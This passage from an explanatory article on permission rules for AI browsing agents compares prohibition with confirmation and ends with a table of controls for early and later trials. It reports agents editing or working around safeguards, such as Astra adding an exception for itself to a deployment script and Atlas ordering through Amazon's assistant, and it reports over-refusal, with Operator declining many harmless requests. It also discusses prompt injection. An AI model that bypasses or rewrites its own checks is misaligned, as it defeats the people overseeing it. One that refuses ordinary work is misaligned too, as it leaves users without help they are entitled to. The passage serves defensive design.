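Users may also switch to a less restrictive tool. Someone tired of Claude refusing to buy groceries could give their card number to an open-source agent that never asks for confirmation. This is plausible, but it would take usage data to show how many people do it. Users can also find a less restrictive option within Claude, whose menu includes "Skip all approvals".

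When a prohibition depends on the model's judgement, the model can also refuse harmless requests. OpenAI trained the first Operator to be especially cautious, and in one standard test it complied with only 55 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 90 per cent for the chat model GPT-4o. The next version refused fewer harmless tasks. A company might still prefer a model that asks for a few confirmations to one that often refuses reasonable work.

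The main argument for prohibition is that it still works when the user isn't paying attention. It also makes failures easy to recognise, because if an agent may never create an account, any account it creates is a failure. If the agent may create accounts with approval, an investigator has to work out whether the user approved the request and understood it.

Users may not think carefully about a step even when the agent hands it to them. A user who takes over on Guardio's fake Walmart site could press the buy button as quickly as they would have approved the order. Prohibiting the agent from completing a step helps most when the user doesn't know about the attack, because a request to take over a password change they didn't expect warns them that something is wrong.

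These arguments support different rules for different actions. Purchases are common and a payment company can enforce limits on them, so a permanent ban blocks many ordinary tasks and adds fairly little protection. Account changes are rare and have no natural limit. On that reasoning, Anthropic's ban on purchases is too strict for everyday use, and its rule on authorisations is too loose.

### Rules in the prompt, in code and at the website

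OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system prompt, so the company can change it quickly if a problem appears. Developers who use OpenAI's models can also adapt the policy to their own products. But the policy works only if the model recognises the situation and then follows the rule, which Astra did not always do in the workplace tests.

Anthropic's list prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is roughly what happens in a successful prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection works because the model cannot always follow that rule.

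Google uses some limits written in code, which don't require the model to understand anything, and others that do. Chrome's fixed list of sensitive sites is a limit in code, but Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or message. The limit on entering a bank's site is therefore firmer than the limit on making a payment.

Blocking an action in code can still leave another way to do it. Atlas couldn't press Amazon's buy button, but it placed an order through Amazon's own assistant. Agents may look for such workarounds without an attacker's help. When OpenAI tested how its models responded to barriers such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards.

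The models obeyed a direct refusal more often. When a second model blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar, Sol retried or looked for a way around the block in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. So a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe way to continue is probably better than a bare error message.

The agent must also not be able to edit the limit. In another of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a safeguard stopped Astra from releasing code from an unreviewed branch. Astra had access to the deployment script, so it added an exception for itself and tried again.

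A website or payment company can usually enforce a limit most reliably, because every request passes through its systems. For example, a mail service that requires a passkey for every change of recovery address doesn't have to detect whether an agent is involved. But the user depends on the service to offer this protection.

### A list for early trials and a looser one for later

The early list is for trials with invented accounts in an isolated workspace. The later list is for an agent that has passed those trials and works in a few real accounts. The last column lists the control that should still work if the model doesn't follow the rule.

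| Action | Early trials | Later use | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading pages, comparing products, adding to a cart | Allowed on listed sites | Allowed on listed sites | Network allowlist |
| Typing personal data into a form | Invented data only | Confirmed, with the data and recipient shown | No other personal data within the agent's reach |
| Placing an order | Prohibited, except with test cards at a copied shop | Confirmed | Single-use payment token with a cap; no stored card |
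| Sending a message or publishing a post | Prohibited, except on test sites | Confirmed, with the full text, account and audience shown | Login that can save drafts but not send, with the user sending the draft |
| Permanent deletion | Prohibited | Confirmed, if a separate backup exists | Backup that the agent can't reach |
| Trades and bank transfers | Prohibited | Prohibited | Login without payment or trading rights |
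| Creating accounts | Prohibited | Prohibited | Sign-up codes sent somewhere the agent can't read |
| Changing passwords, recovery details or second factors | Prohibited | Prohibited | Fresh passkey check by the website |
| Granting authorisations, creating keys, making private material public | Prohibited | Prohibited | Administrator approval or a login without these rights |
| Getting past a CAPTCHA or a security warning | Prohibited | Prohibited | Browser setting that blocks unsafe connections |

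The early list bans orders and messages because nobody yet knows how the agent behaves, though many of these actions would be acceptable with a confirmation. The tester can still use test cards and test sites to check whether the agent asks for confirmation at the right moment. The tests should include both tasks where the agent should ask and tasks where it should proceed without asking, because an agent that asks before every click would pass every test of the first kind but annoy its user.

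Orders, messages and deletion move to confirmation later because people need them often and the controls in the last column can limit the damage. Saving drafts offers little more protection than asking for confirmation if the user sends them without reading them.

Trades stay prohibited even though a payment cap might limit the loss, because prices can change between the approval and the trade, and nobody can reverse a bad trade at the original price. OpenAI's first Operator also refused trades. Account creation is also prohibited because the agent would then hold a login that the user might not know about, as happened in the UK institute's test.

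A task may sometimes require one of the prohibited actions. If a shop requires an account, for example, the agent can stop, explain why and let the user open it. The user should go to the shop's site directly, not through a link from the agent, because a page could have made up the requirement.

The tester should loosen one rule at a time, starting with small orders at a single shop. If the agent attempts a prohibited action and an outside control blocks it, the tester should still count the attempt as a failure, because the next attempt may be on a site without that control.
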